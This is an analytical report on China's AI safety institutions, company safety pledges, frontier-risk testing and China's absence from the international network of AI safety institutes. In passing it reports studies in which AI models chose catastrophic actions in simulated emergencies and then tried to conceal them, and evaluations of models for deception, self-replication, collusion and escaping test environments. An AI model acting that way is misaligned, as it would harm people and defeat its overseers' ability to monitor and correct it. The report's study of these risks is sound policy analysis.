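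The Chinese text is weaker on this point. It calls for early warning (预警) of systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, but it does not mention "thresholds". A threshold is something a model can measurably cross, whereas early warning could mean only watching for trouble. The translators may just have been trying to write natural English, but the "thresholds" appear only in the English version, which is meant for foreigners, and this matters to anyone citing them as a Chinese position. Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risk and the red lines, so the founders did not hide the alarming parts from Chinese readers.

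The first proposal is also hard to reconcile with Fu's article. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), nobody can reliably stop the model from spreading. A government that wanted to curb dangerous models would have to prevent some open releases, and the proposals do not mention that.

The six recommendations are addressed to the world, and the body that made them had no power to carry them out. None contains a date, a sum of money or a task specifically for China.

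### Why did the state support it?

Singer and colleagues argue that sincere scholars won the backing of Chinese leaders who mainly wanted a part in global discussions. On their account, the leaders got a credible team of representatives without having to restrict the domestic developers they were relying on for economic growth.

The claim about the scholars holds up well. They spoke out in China as well as at foreign conferences, and they did so before CnAISDA existed. Some also do safety research. Xu Wei, a Tsinghua computer scientist who appears on CnAISDA's website, co-wrote a paper that placed 12 leading AI models in simulated emergencies such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reported that over 14,400 runs, many of the models chose catastrophic actions on their own and then tried to conceal them. Scholars who only wanted invitations to Paris would not have needed to do this much. Fu's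 motives are harder to judge, since she is a career diplomat and also used the launch to promote Chinese open-source models. However, she had already led work on principles for controllable AI in 2019.

Singer and colleagues infer, mostly from CnAISDA's design, that the Chinese government wanted representation more than safety. CnAISDA works abroad, imposes nothing on Chinese companies and costs very little. The inference is reasonable, but rivalry among institutions would have produced much the same design. If several ministries and laboratories each wanted the role and nobody senior would choose between them, the result would be a coalition with no director and no budget, whatever the leadership thought about AI risk.

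The delay also counts somewhat against the view that the government mainly wanted standing. A government eager to join international talks could have named Tsinghua or CAICT as its institute in early 2024. China took 15 months after Bletchley to launch one and missed the first meeting of the international network. DigiChina thought the lack of an institute at least partly explained that absence. But officials may have feared the embarrassment of naming an institute and getting no invitation, and a government that cares about its standing might well wait for that reason.

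The government may also have handled domestic AI risks through other bodies. Within three weeks of the Paris launch, China issued a revised national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. A few days later, Xi chaired a Politburo meeting that treated AI as a matter of public security, together with disasters and food and drug safety. Another Politburo session, in April 2025, called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" for AI. If regulators and security agencies were expected to do this work, CnAISDA's weakness at home would not show that the leadership was indifferent to the risks.

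That defence would be stronger if another Chinese body were testing frontier models with real authority. Asia Society found in mid-2026 that Beijing still lacked a "clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up swiftly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Third Plenum had asked for something very similar more than two years earlier. The United States has no settled arrangement for governing frontier models either, as Asia Society pointed out, so slowness alone does not prove insincerity. But the division of labour has so far left the domestic work largely undone.

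### Have the scholars influenced the leadership?

Singer and colleagues saw signs that CnAISDA might be shaping the views of China's leaders, and cited Xi's remarks at the April 2025 Politburo session. But the expert who briefed that session was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier risks before the session, according to Concordia AI. Three months later he warned a conference in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. The concern had evidently spread beyond the coalition, and the leadership may have picked it up from someone outside it.

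They also proposed treating WAIC, the Shanghai conference in July 2025, as a test of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. CnAISDA had its own prominent session, but the most specific safety commitments to come out of it were voluntary ones for companies.

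Xi used the phrase "loss of control" about AI at the 2026 conference. DigiChina identified this as his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular, but doubted that it showed a concern with alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as the international safety community understands it. Yao, Xue and Zeng had been saying such things for years, so the remark is consistent with their having some influence. A regulation or budget that drew on CnAISDA's advice would be much better evidence, but there is no public sign of either.

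Singer and colleagues are probably right about the scholars. Their account of the state is plausible but not established, because a leadership that was fairly worried about AI but unwilling to choose between its own institutions would have left much the same evidence.

### What CnAISDA has done since

After Paris, CnAISDA did little in public for five months. Its first major event was a three-hour plenary at WAIC on 26 July 2025, the first time a main session of the conference had focused on safety. Four Turing Award winners took part, including Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CAICT advises the industry ministry and helps to set standards, so his warning probably matters more for policy than a professor's would. In AI Frontiers' assessment, many in the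 audience were hearing for the first time about subjects such as the technical verification of international agreements.

The plenary also produced a revised version of the safety pledges that Chinese companies had made the previous December. According to CAICT's account, republished by the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss, CnAISDA provided the platform and the pledges were issued in the name of its members. CAICT led the project and promised to work with the companies to carry out the pledges.

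Chinese institutions have not always used the CnAISDA label. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Tsinghua's experts joined the preparatory work and a side event on frontier AI safety, the kind of occasion CnAISDA was meant for. I-AIIG described their work there without mentioning CnAISDA. The following month, unnamed experts from CnAISDA attended the meeting with the Safe AI Forum in Beijing, where the visitors presented research on international agreements about extreme AI risks.

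On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue during WAIC. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reported more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how to assess the risks of frontier models, how to develop safety standards, and how countries might recognise one another's standards.

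The programme was more technical than the one in Paris. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation of frontier AI and named three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over systems that act for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, Xu Wei about safety benchmarks, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory about a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety work. The participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have. I-AIIG reported no agreement or joint project, though such a private meeting may be useful without one.

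### Staff, budget and status in 2026

CnAISDA had the same eight members in July 2026 as at its launch, and I-AIIG still described it as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue. Asia Society also classed it as a network, not an agency, and confirmed that it does not test models. I-AIIG wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", which sounds like a wider role than representing China. But the research presented that evening came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, and Tsinghua provided three of the four co-hosts.

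AI Frontiers gave the last explicit account of CnAISDA's resources in October 2025, when CnAISDA still lacked dedicated staff, its own budget and a Chinese website. It may have hired a few people since then without announcing it. A large new budget or testing team would be harder to miss, and Asia Society's description from mid-2026 makes either unlikely. The only clear change in CnAISDA's status since the launch is Huo's confirmation that the government supports it.

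Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the international AI organisation China was planning in Shanghai would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation, WAICO, was founded on 16 July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA was still active two days later, when it held its dialogue in the same city, but unlike WAICO it lacks member states and Xi's personal attention.

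## What Chinese companies and laboratories did about the risks

CnAISDA has no power over the companies that build frontier AI in China, so action against catastrophic risk had to come from the companies, the state-backed laboratories and the regulators. The engagement reading predicts such action, while the presence reading predicts little. Until 2026 the evidence mostly supported the presence reading. In 2026 some leading Chinese developers began to delay releases or publish safety policies, although Chinese law did not require either.

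### The pledges

Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Singer and colleagues recorded that two other Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. The original signatories had until the Paris summit to publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed a separate Chinese pledge from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the three start-ups above. According to Concordia AI, the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models (for instance by attacking them to find weaknesses), protect their data and infrastructure, become more transparent and open to outside oversight, and research frontier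 safety. CAICT asked them to report to it by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets. This follow-up suggests that CAICT took the pledge seriously, but outsiders cannot check the reports unless CAICT publishes them.

The Chinese pledge puts less emphasis on thresholds than the Seoul pledge does. A company could fulfil most of the Chinese pledge by hiring a safety team and running tests, even if it then released the model regardless of the results.

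The companies renewed the pledge under CnAISDA's name at WAIC in July 2025. The new version had slightly more on international cooperation and frontier risks. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek, by then China's best-known developer, was missing from the second round. The reason is unclear.

| Pledge | Chinese signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu AI, then 01.AI and MiniMax in February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and neither develop nor deploy a model that cannot stay below them |
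| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek | Safety teams, testing, security, transparency and safety research |
| Revised commitments, WAIC, July 2025 | A second group, without DeepSeek | Much the same, with slightly more on frontier risks |

### Did the companies keep their promises?

In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and called compliance worldwide "patchy". A November 2025 update to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul alone, so some of the non-Chinese signatories had probably missed the deadline too.

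Still, most of the leading Western developers had gone much further than the Chinese ones by publishing safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes policies with conditions for halting development and deployment if a company could not manage the risks. The Chinese signatories had not published such policies. A policy of this kind does not prove that a company would stop, but it gives outsiders something to hold the company to.

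California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, something they had previously done by choice. No Chinese law contains a similar requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices California faces in implementing the act.

An October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported that 31 of them had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model. Only nine had one at or before launch. SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity news site, added that in 16 cases the results came out after the release, with a median delay of 42 days, and that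 only three documents covered a model's abilities in cyberattack or biology.

The headline figure makes the companies look worse than it should. The count starts three years before the Seoul summit, and a fair comparison would require the same count for American and European companies. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, so the count is better evidence of whether they kept their promise of transparency than of whether they kept their promise to test. But older releases do not fully explain the result. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and Chinese companies released most of these models after the first pledges.

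### The Shanghai laboratory's framework and tests

The best Chinese work on frontier risk in 2025 came from a laboratory rather than a company. During WAIC that July, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which developers can use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They published a second version in July 2026.

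The framework sets two kinds of limit. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as an AI system escaping human control. A yellow line is an early warning, such as an ability that would make that outcome easier to reach. To judge how close a model is to either line, evaluators look at where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. They then place the model in a green, yellow, or red zone. A developer can release a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and specific approval, and a red model calls for restrictions on development as well as deployment. The framework is close to what the Seoul signatories had promised to write for themselves.

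The two organisations also applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models. Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, reports the results in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models had reached the yellow zone.

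AI Frontiers noted that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. It also noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the laboratory's work as converging with British and American evaluations in subjects and methods. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on deception or weapons of mass destruction. AI Frontiers still judged the Chinese field to be much less mature than the British and American fields.

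Models have improved greatly since July 2025, so the absence of red-line results then is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The laboratory updated its tests in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adding more complex cyber scenarios and a study of how agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It also tested ways to reduce the risks. The update covered five areas but left out biological and chemical risks and collusion.

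Other Chinese groups now do similar work. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute produced a frontier risk benchmark, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that Concordia AI set up in 2025 to track models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both updates are in the archive of its *AI Safety in China*.

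This work is harder to dismiss than a summit speech, because staff at a state-backed laboratory spent time testing for the dangers that the Bletchley Declaration describes and published the results, some of them unfavourable to Chinese models. The presence reading does not rule out such work, but it gives little reason to expect a second, more difficult round.

The tests cannot stop a release. The Shanghai laboratory can put a company's model in the yellow zone, but the company can ignore the result. Some official institutions also have other priorities. Singer and colleagues found that evaluations by CnAISDA's members range from checks for output that might harm China's national image to checks for advice on dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a central government white paper that warned of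 AI's misuse in chemistry but did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. Other Chinese government bodies, however, have raised AI risks in the nuclear and biological fields.

### Companies begin to hold back, 2026

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes the Seoul promise harder to keep. A company that offers a model only through its own service can check who its users are, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of this, and others can remove the model's safety training.

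*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Concordia AI and Zhipu from November 2026, adapts the Shanghai framework to models with public weights. It argues that developers should judge an open model by what a capable attacker could do with it after removing its safeguards, and so treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. It also considers how well a society can absorb the harm, since open models help defenders as well. It recommends that developers release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line.

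The framework by Tse and colleagues has two limitations. It recommends a "holistic judgment" of whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company could usually defend either decision. Its list of risks also omits loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse. They do keep the Shanghai framework's red lines for loss of control.

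Zhipu had already tried a staged release. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong cyber abilities, without publishing the weights. Approved security partners evaluated the model first, wider access came next, and Zhipu planned to publish the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release. The claim seems right, although Concordia AI is not independent of Zhipu, as the two later wrote the open-weight framework together.

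Zhipu's staged release gave defenders a little time and demanded little of the company. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that the weights were due on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were out, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, concluded in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards against misuse. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had judged the previous model, GLM-5.2, more favourably. It found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against manipulation than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who run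 such a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

At the end of October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had acted to limit its models' role in cyberattacks. When a developer builds in such a safeguard largely determines whether it survives the release of the weights. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models that never learned dangerous material resisted later tampering much better than models whose developers had tried to fix them after training.

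DeepSeek published a risk management policy on its website on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reported that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will sort its unreleased models into three risk tiers, and the policy sets out how the company assesses risks, reduces them and approves releases. As written, the policy resembles what the Seoul signatories promised, but DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul or sign the second Chinese pledge. It is too early to know whether the policy will delay a model's release.

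These steps only partly change the October 2025 verdict. Zhipu has helped to write a framework with red lines, but the framework is general guidance for developers and does not bind Zhipu. It is unclear whether 01.AI or MiniMax has published anything comparable. On a strict reading, the Chinese signatories have still not done what they promised in Seoul, although Zhipu has come much closer.

### What Chinese law requires

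China regulates AI heavily, but its binding rules mostly concern other dangers. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to conduct safety evaluations, which Singer and colleagues say focus primarily on politically sensitive content. A revision added AI to the Cybersecurity Law but, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, created no new binding obligations for developers.

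Frontier risks appear mainly in guidance from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator. It has issued a new version of its safety framework each September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the second version was not binding but might preview future standards and perhaps regulation. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more alarmed in tone. It describes AI that has begun to speed up its own improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The next page makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance. SecurityLab noted that the third version also covers systems that deceive their evaluators or escape from isolated test environments, but sets no compulsory thresholds for the most powerful models.

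China is developing more detailed standards. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan listing 24 current and future standards, with new ones planned on loss of control and risk assessment. More than 200 organisations sent people to a meeting in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Such standards bind companies only if a law or regulator makes them compulsory.

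The proposal that comes closest to a binding rule on a frontier risk is an October 2026 plan by China's commerce and science ministries to control exports of 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls would not end the release of open weights. The proposal is still a draft, and it covers exports, so a company could go on building and selling the same technology in China.

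No general AI law appears imminent either, though Chinese experts had drafted versions of one by October 2026. The evidence on enforceable rules therefore still favours the presence reading, or at least the view that the government puts growth first. The engagement reading has more support from the evidence on testing and, since the summer of 2026, some from what the companies have done.

### Did the ideas come from the summits?

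Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about AI safety spread into China through international forums, without a treaty or a formal institution, and took a Chinese form. AI Frontiers calls this "organic diffusion". On this account, the summits mattered even though their declarations required nothing, because Chinese scientists and officials brought home the ideas of safety institutes, company pledges and risk thresholds.

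The company pledges fit this account well. The Chinese alliance produced its version seven months after Seoul, and AI Frontiers found that it closely mirrored the Seoul text. When CAICT asked companies how they assessed risk, it referred them to the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the laboratories, the Shanghai researchers' use of British software is a very direct link.

Similarities between Chinese and Western work are not always evidence of a summit's influence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their policies before the Seoul summit, so CAICT could have copied them without it. Experts from a Chinese national laboratory, commenting on TC260's first framework, quoted Geoffrey Hinton and a statement by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The British institute published Inspect for anyone to use. As many ideas may have reached China through companies, scientists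 and published software as through the governments' meetings. The Chinese companies' pledge has much of the Seoul text's structure but puts less emphasis on thresholds, which might have forced the companies to withhold a product.

A rival explanation is that China would have taken the same steps for domestic reasons. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and the science ministry called for human control of AI in 2021, two years before Bletchley. Geopolitechs doubts that academic debate has much influence on policy. It describes a cautious internet regulator that has avoided new binding laws and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. In its prefaces, TC260 also points to technology as a reason for the updates. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reported that the second framework attributed the update to technical breakthroughs.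 The third refers to agents, automated cyberattacks and self-improving AI. But a Chinese standards body was unlikely to credit a British summit, so these prefaces are weak evidence against outside influence.

The abilities of Chinese models explain the timing of the companies' actions better than the summit commitments do. Little happened until the summer of 2026, when the models had come close to the frontier in cyber abilities. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent for that reason. If the summits had been the main cause, one would expect the signatories to act first, and within a year or so of signing. Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, did act first, but Moonshot and DeepSeek followed without having signed them, and both Zhipu and Moonshot were responding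 to the danger of cyberattack.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China offers a more political explanation in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*. Schaefer argues that tighter regulation and a willingness to slow releases make sense for a government that sees the AI race as a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world uses and who sets the global rules. That would explain why Beijing tolerates some delay, but not why the Shanghai laboratory tests for self-replication and deception, which few foreign customers are likely to ask about.

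The evidence supports a narrower version of the diffusion argument. Foreign work clearly shaped how Chinese laboratories test models and how the companies worded their pledges, and the Seoul summit probably influenced the pledges' form and timing. There is little sign that the summits changed what the Chinese state requires of developers. Drafts or correspondence from CAICT could show how much its staff took from the Seoul text. If they took a lot, inviting China had some effect on safety, even if Beijing accepted mainly for status, because the ideas reached the people who write China's standards and test its models.

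## China outside the international network of AI safety institutes

Chinese laboratories test frontier models with methods partly taken from abroad, but no Chinese body belongs to the international network where other countries' institutes compare those methods. The network has had the same ten members since it first met in November 2024. China's absence could suggest indifference to the technical work on AI risk only if China had a real chance to join.

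### What the network does

The network grew out of the annex to the Seoul Declaration, which leaders adopted in a session that China could not attend. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They held their first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST described the meeting in its launch fact sheet as a technical working meeting on AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models and the assessment of risks from advanced systems.

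Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it invented things when it should have kept to a given text. The test did not cover weapons or loss of control. The most useful lesson was that small differences in method could noticeably change the results, so two institutes might disagree about a model only because they ran the test differently. The exercise was a pilot for a broader one before the Paris summit.

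Governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The American development agency USAID was to provide $3.8 million of this, but Singer and colleagues noted in June 2025 that the Trump administration's cuts to the agency had put that money in doubt.

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name for the network that omits the word "safety". Britain became "Network Coordinator", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing. At a meeting in Seoul later that year, it presented its first guide for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI,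 says the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out everything a model can do. Chinese testers can read the guide, but they took no part in the discussions behind it and had no vote on its contents.

### How does a country join?

The network has no public rule for how a country becomes a member. Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, or for making any other decision. They thought it was better understood as a gathering than an organisation. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) suggested that applicants should first show a minimum of expertise and capacity. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposed a secretariat that would manage admissions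 and draft terms of reference. The network's later announcements list the members but give no procedure for joining.

The organisers seem to have invited the founding members they wanted, without following even an unwritten rule. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul annex but attended only as part of the European Union's delegation, while Kenya received a seat without having signed. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that neither Kenya nor Australia had an institute at the time.

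The American announcement in 2024 called the ten members "initial", which implied that others would join, but the list that AISI published after the 2026 meeting in Seoul is the same as the one from San Francisco. India isn't on it, although it announced an institute in January 2025 and hosted the February 2026 summit where the network planned to meet. China's absence would look more unusual if the network had admitted several new members.

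### Why was China missing in San Francisco?

The three private guesses that DigiChina recorded were a slow Chinese bureaucracy, deliberate exclusion by the organisers, and fear of an embarrassing refusal.

There is good evidence that the bureaucracy was slow. Elmgren and Guest thought the rivalry between the Beijing and Shanghai bodies might be worse because existing institutes differed so much that China had no standard model to copy. They also suspected that Chinese leaders disliked the idea of following a trend that Britain and the United States had started. This explains why China had no institute, but not why it had no seat in the network, since Kenya and Australia got seats without one. DigiChina's view that the missing institute at least partly kept China out is a reasonable account of what the organisers might have said, but they clearly did not apply that condition to every country.

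The record better supports the reading that China was deliberately excluded. Elmgren and Guest state that China was not among the countries invited to San Francisco, and they note reports that some American officials had already opposed inviting it to Bletchley. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, was friendlier in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, saying that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism and that her department was still working out which other scientists might come. Her remarks left room for individual Chinese scientists to attend, but not for China to take part as a member.

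Without testimony from Chinese officials, it is almost impossible to check whether they feared a refusal. That explanation is also compatible with the second, because officials would have had little to fear if they had expected a welcome. Elmgren and Guest argued that the prospect of exclusion reduced China's incentive to create an institute. If they are right, some of China's apparent slowness was a response to the organisers.

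### Did CnAISDA's launch change anything?

CnAISDA's launch in February 2025 gave China a self-described counterpart to the other institutes, so the lack of one could no longer explain its absence from the network. The week before the launch, DigiChina wrote that the new body might help China join, but expected opposition to continue. On its website, CnAISDA offered to represent China in "dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions around the world. China was still not a member when the network met in Seoul in 2026.

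Public sources do not show whether China applied to join the network, was invited or was turned down, so claims that China "refused to join" or that the network "rejected" it are guesses. CnAISDA's offer was general, and neither CnAISDA nor the Chinese government is known to have followed it with a request to join. No member has said publicly that the network considered China and turned it down.

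Two facts also weaken this test. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before CnAISDA's launch, so the politics of admission changed at almost the same time as China's eligibility. CnAISDA also may not have seemed a suitable member, because NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the network as made up of "government bodies", and CnAISDA is not known to be one.

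CnAISDA's form as a coalition was probably not a decisive obstacle. According to CSIS, Singapore's institute belongs to a centre at Nanyang Technological University and South Korea's to a government-funded research organisation. France and Canada also have coalitions. If the network's members had wanted China to join, they could have accepted CnAISDA or asked Beijing to name one of the coalition's stronger laboratories.

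Exclusion is therefore the best explanation for China's absence in November 2024. Since then, neither side has probably tried very hard, because the Americans did not want China in the network and Beijing did not want to ask for a seat it would probably not get. Even this is somewhat uncertain, because India is also absent and the network may simply have stopped expanding. On any of these explanations, China's absence is very weak evidence of how worried its government is about AI safety.

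### Contacts without membership

Chinese experts and foreign institutes have met outside the network. In October 2024, a month before the network met in San Francisco, the British institute visited Zeng Yi's Beijing-AISI. Elmgren and Guest cite the visit as an example of Beijing-AISI's national ambitions, but it is also evidence that Britain was willing to talk to Chinese counterparts before China had named an official counterpart.

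Some Chinese experts then attended parts of the San Francisco meeting as individuals, according to DigiChina. They came from institutions that do work similar to an AI safety institute's. If the engagement reading is right, China would send people to technical meetings as well as high-profile ones. This meeting was technical, with no declaration to sign and little publicity to gain, so their attendance is modest evidence for that reading. It shows more about the experts than about the government, and would be stronger evidence if Beijing had chosen them.

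Singapore has gone furthest of the network's members in working with China. Singer and colleagues report that it worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of CnAISDA's eight members, on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. They mention the project in a single clause, so it is hard to judge how much the two sides shared. Still, it shows that a network member can do practical testing with a Chinese laboratory. Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and other members might find such a project harder to defend at home.

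The United States has done less. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* concluded in mid-2026 that American officials, including those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had "not engaged seriously" with China's AI safety community. Admitting a few Chinese scientists to the San Francisco meeting does little to contradict that. Members of American, British, Singaporean and South Korean delegations attended CnAISDA's dialogue in Shanghai in July 2026, so at least four countries in the network have now had some contact with the coalition.

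### The Entity List

The most concrete legal obstacle also involves BAAI. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after CnAISDA's launch, the American government added the academy to its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused BAAI of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice gives no evidence for the accusation.

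BAAI immediately protested, calling itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and saying the decision had no factual basis (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). "Private" is a questionable description of a laboratory with state backing, but that backing does not make the military claim true. BAAI also pointed to its public research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

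Anyone sending BAAI an item covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. The restriction also covers some goods made outside the United States, so it could affect a partner such as Singapore. It will be hard to undo because the American interdepartmental committee that runs the list can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

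AI Frontiers explained that the listing prohibits trade and transfers of technology but not non-commercial contact, and that the boundary is unclear on a subject as technical as AI. Officials could presumably discuss risk thresholds with BAAI's scientists. Handing over unpublished testing software might be prohibited, and a cautious government lawyer would probably advise against it. AI Frontiers expected this uncertainty to have a chilling effect.

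The effect of BAAI's listing on China's chances of joining the network depends on who would represent China. The March 2025 notice includes none of CnAISDA's other seven members, so foreign institutes could deal with Tsinghua University, for example, without being affected by that listing. A seat for CnAISDA as a whole would be more awkward because BAAI is a member.

### American institutes and Chinese models

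A second obstacle is that CAISI, the American member of the network, treats Chinese AI partly as a security threat. Its parent agency, NIST, tests Chinese models and publishes its judgements, as it did with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Asia Society thought that any serious technical discussion with China would need CAISI's expertise, but that its role in "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese companies made it an awkward diplomatic counterpart.

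Testing another country's models is not hostile in itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests American models, and institutes that tested only domestic models would miss much of the danger. The stated purpose matters more. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which is hard to read as anything but an argument against a Chinese seat. The British press release on the change of name has no such language and focuses on public trust and the science of measurement, so the network may not share the American aim. But the network seems to work by consensus, so the United States could presumably block a candidate it opposed.

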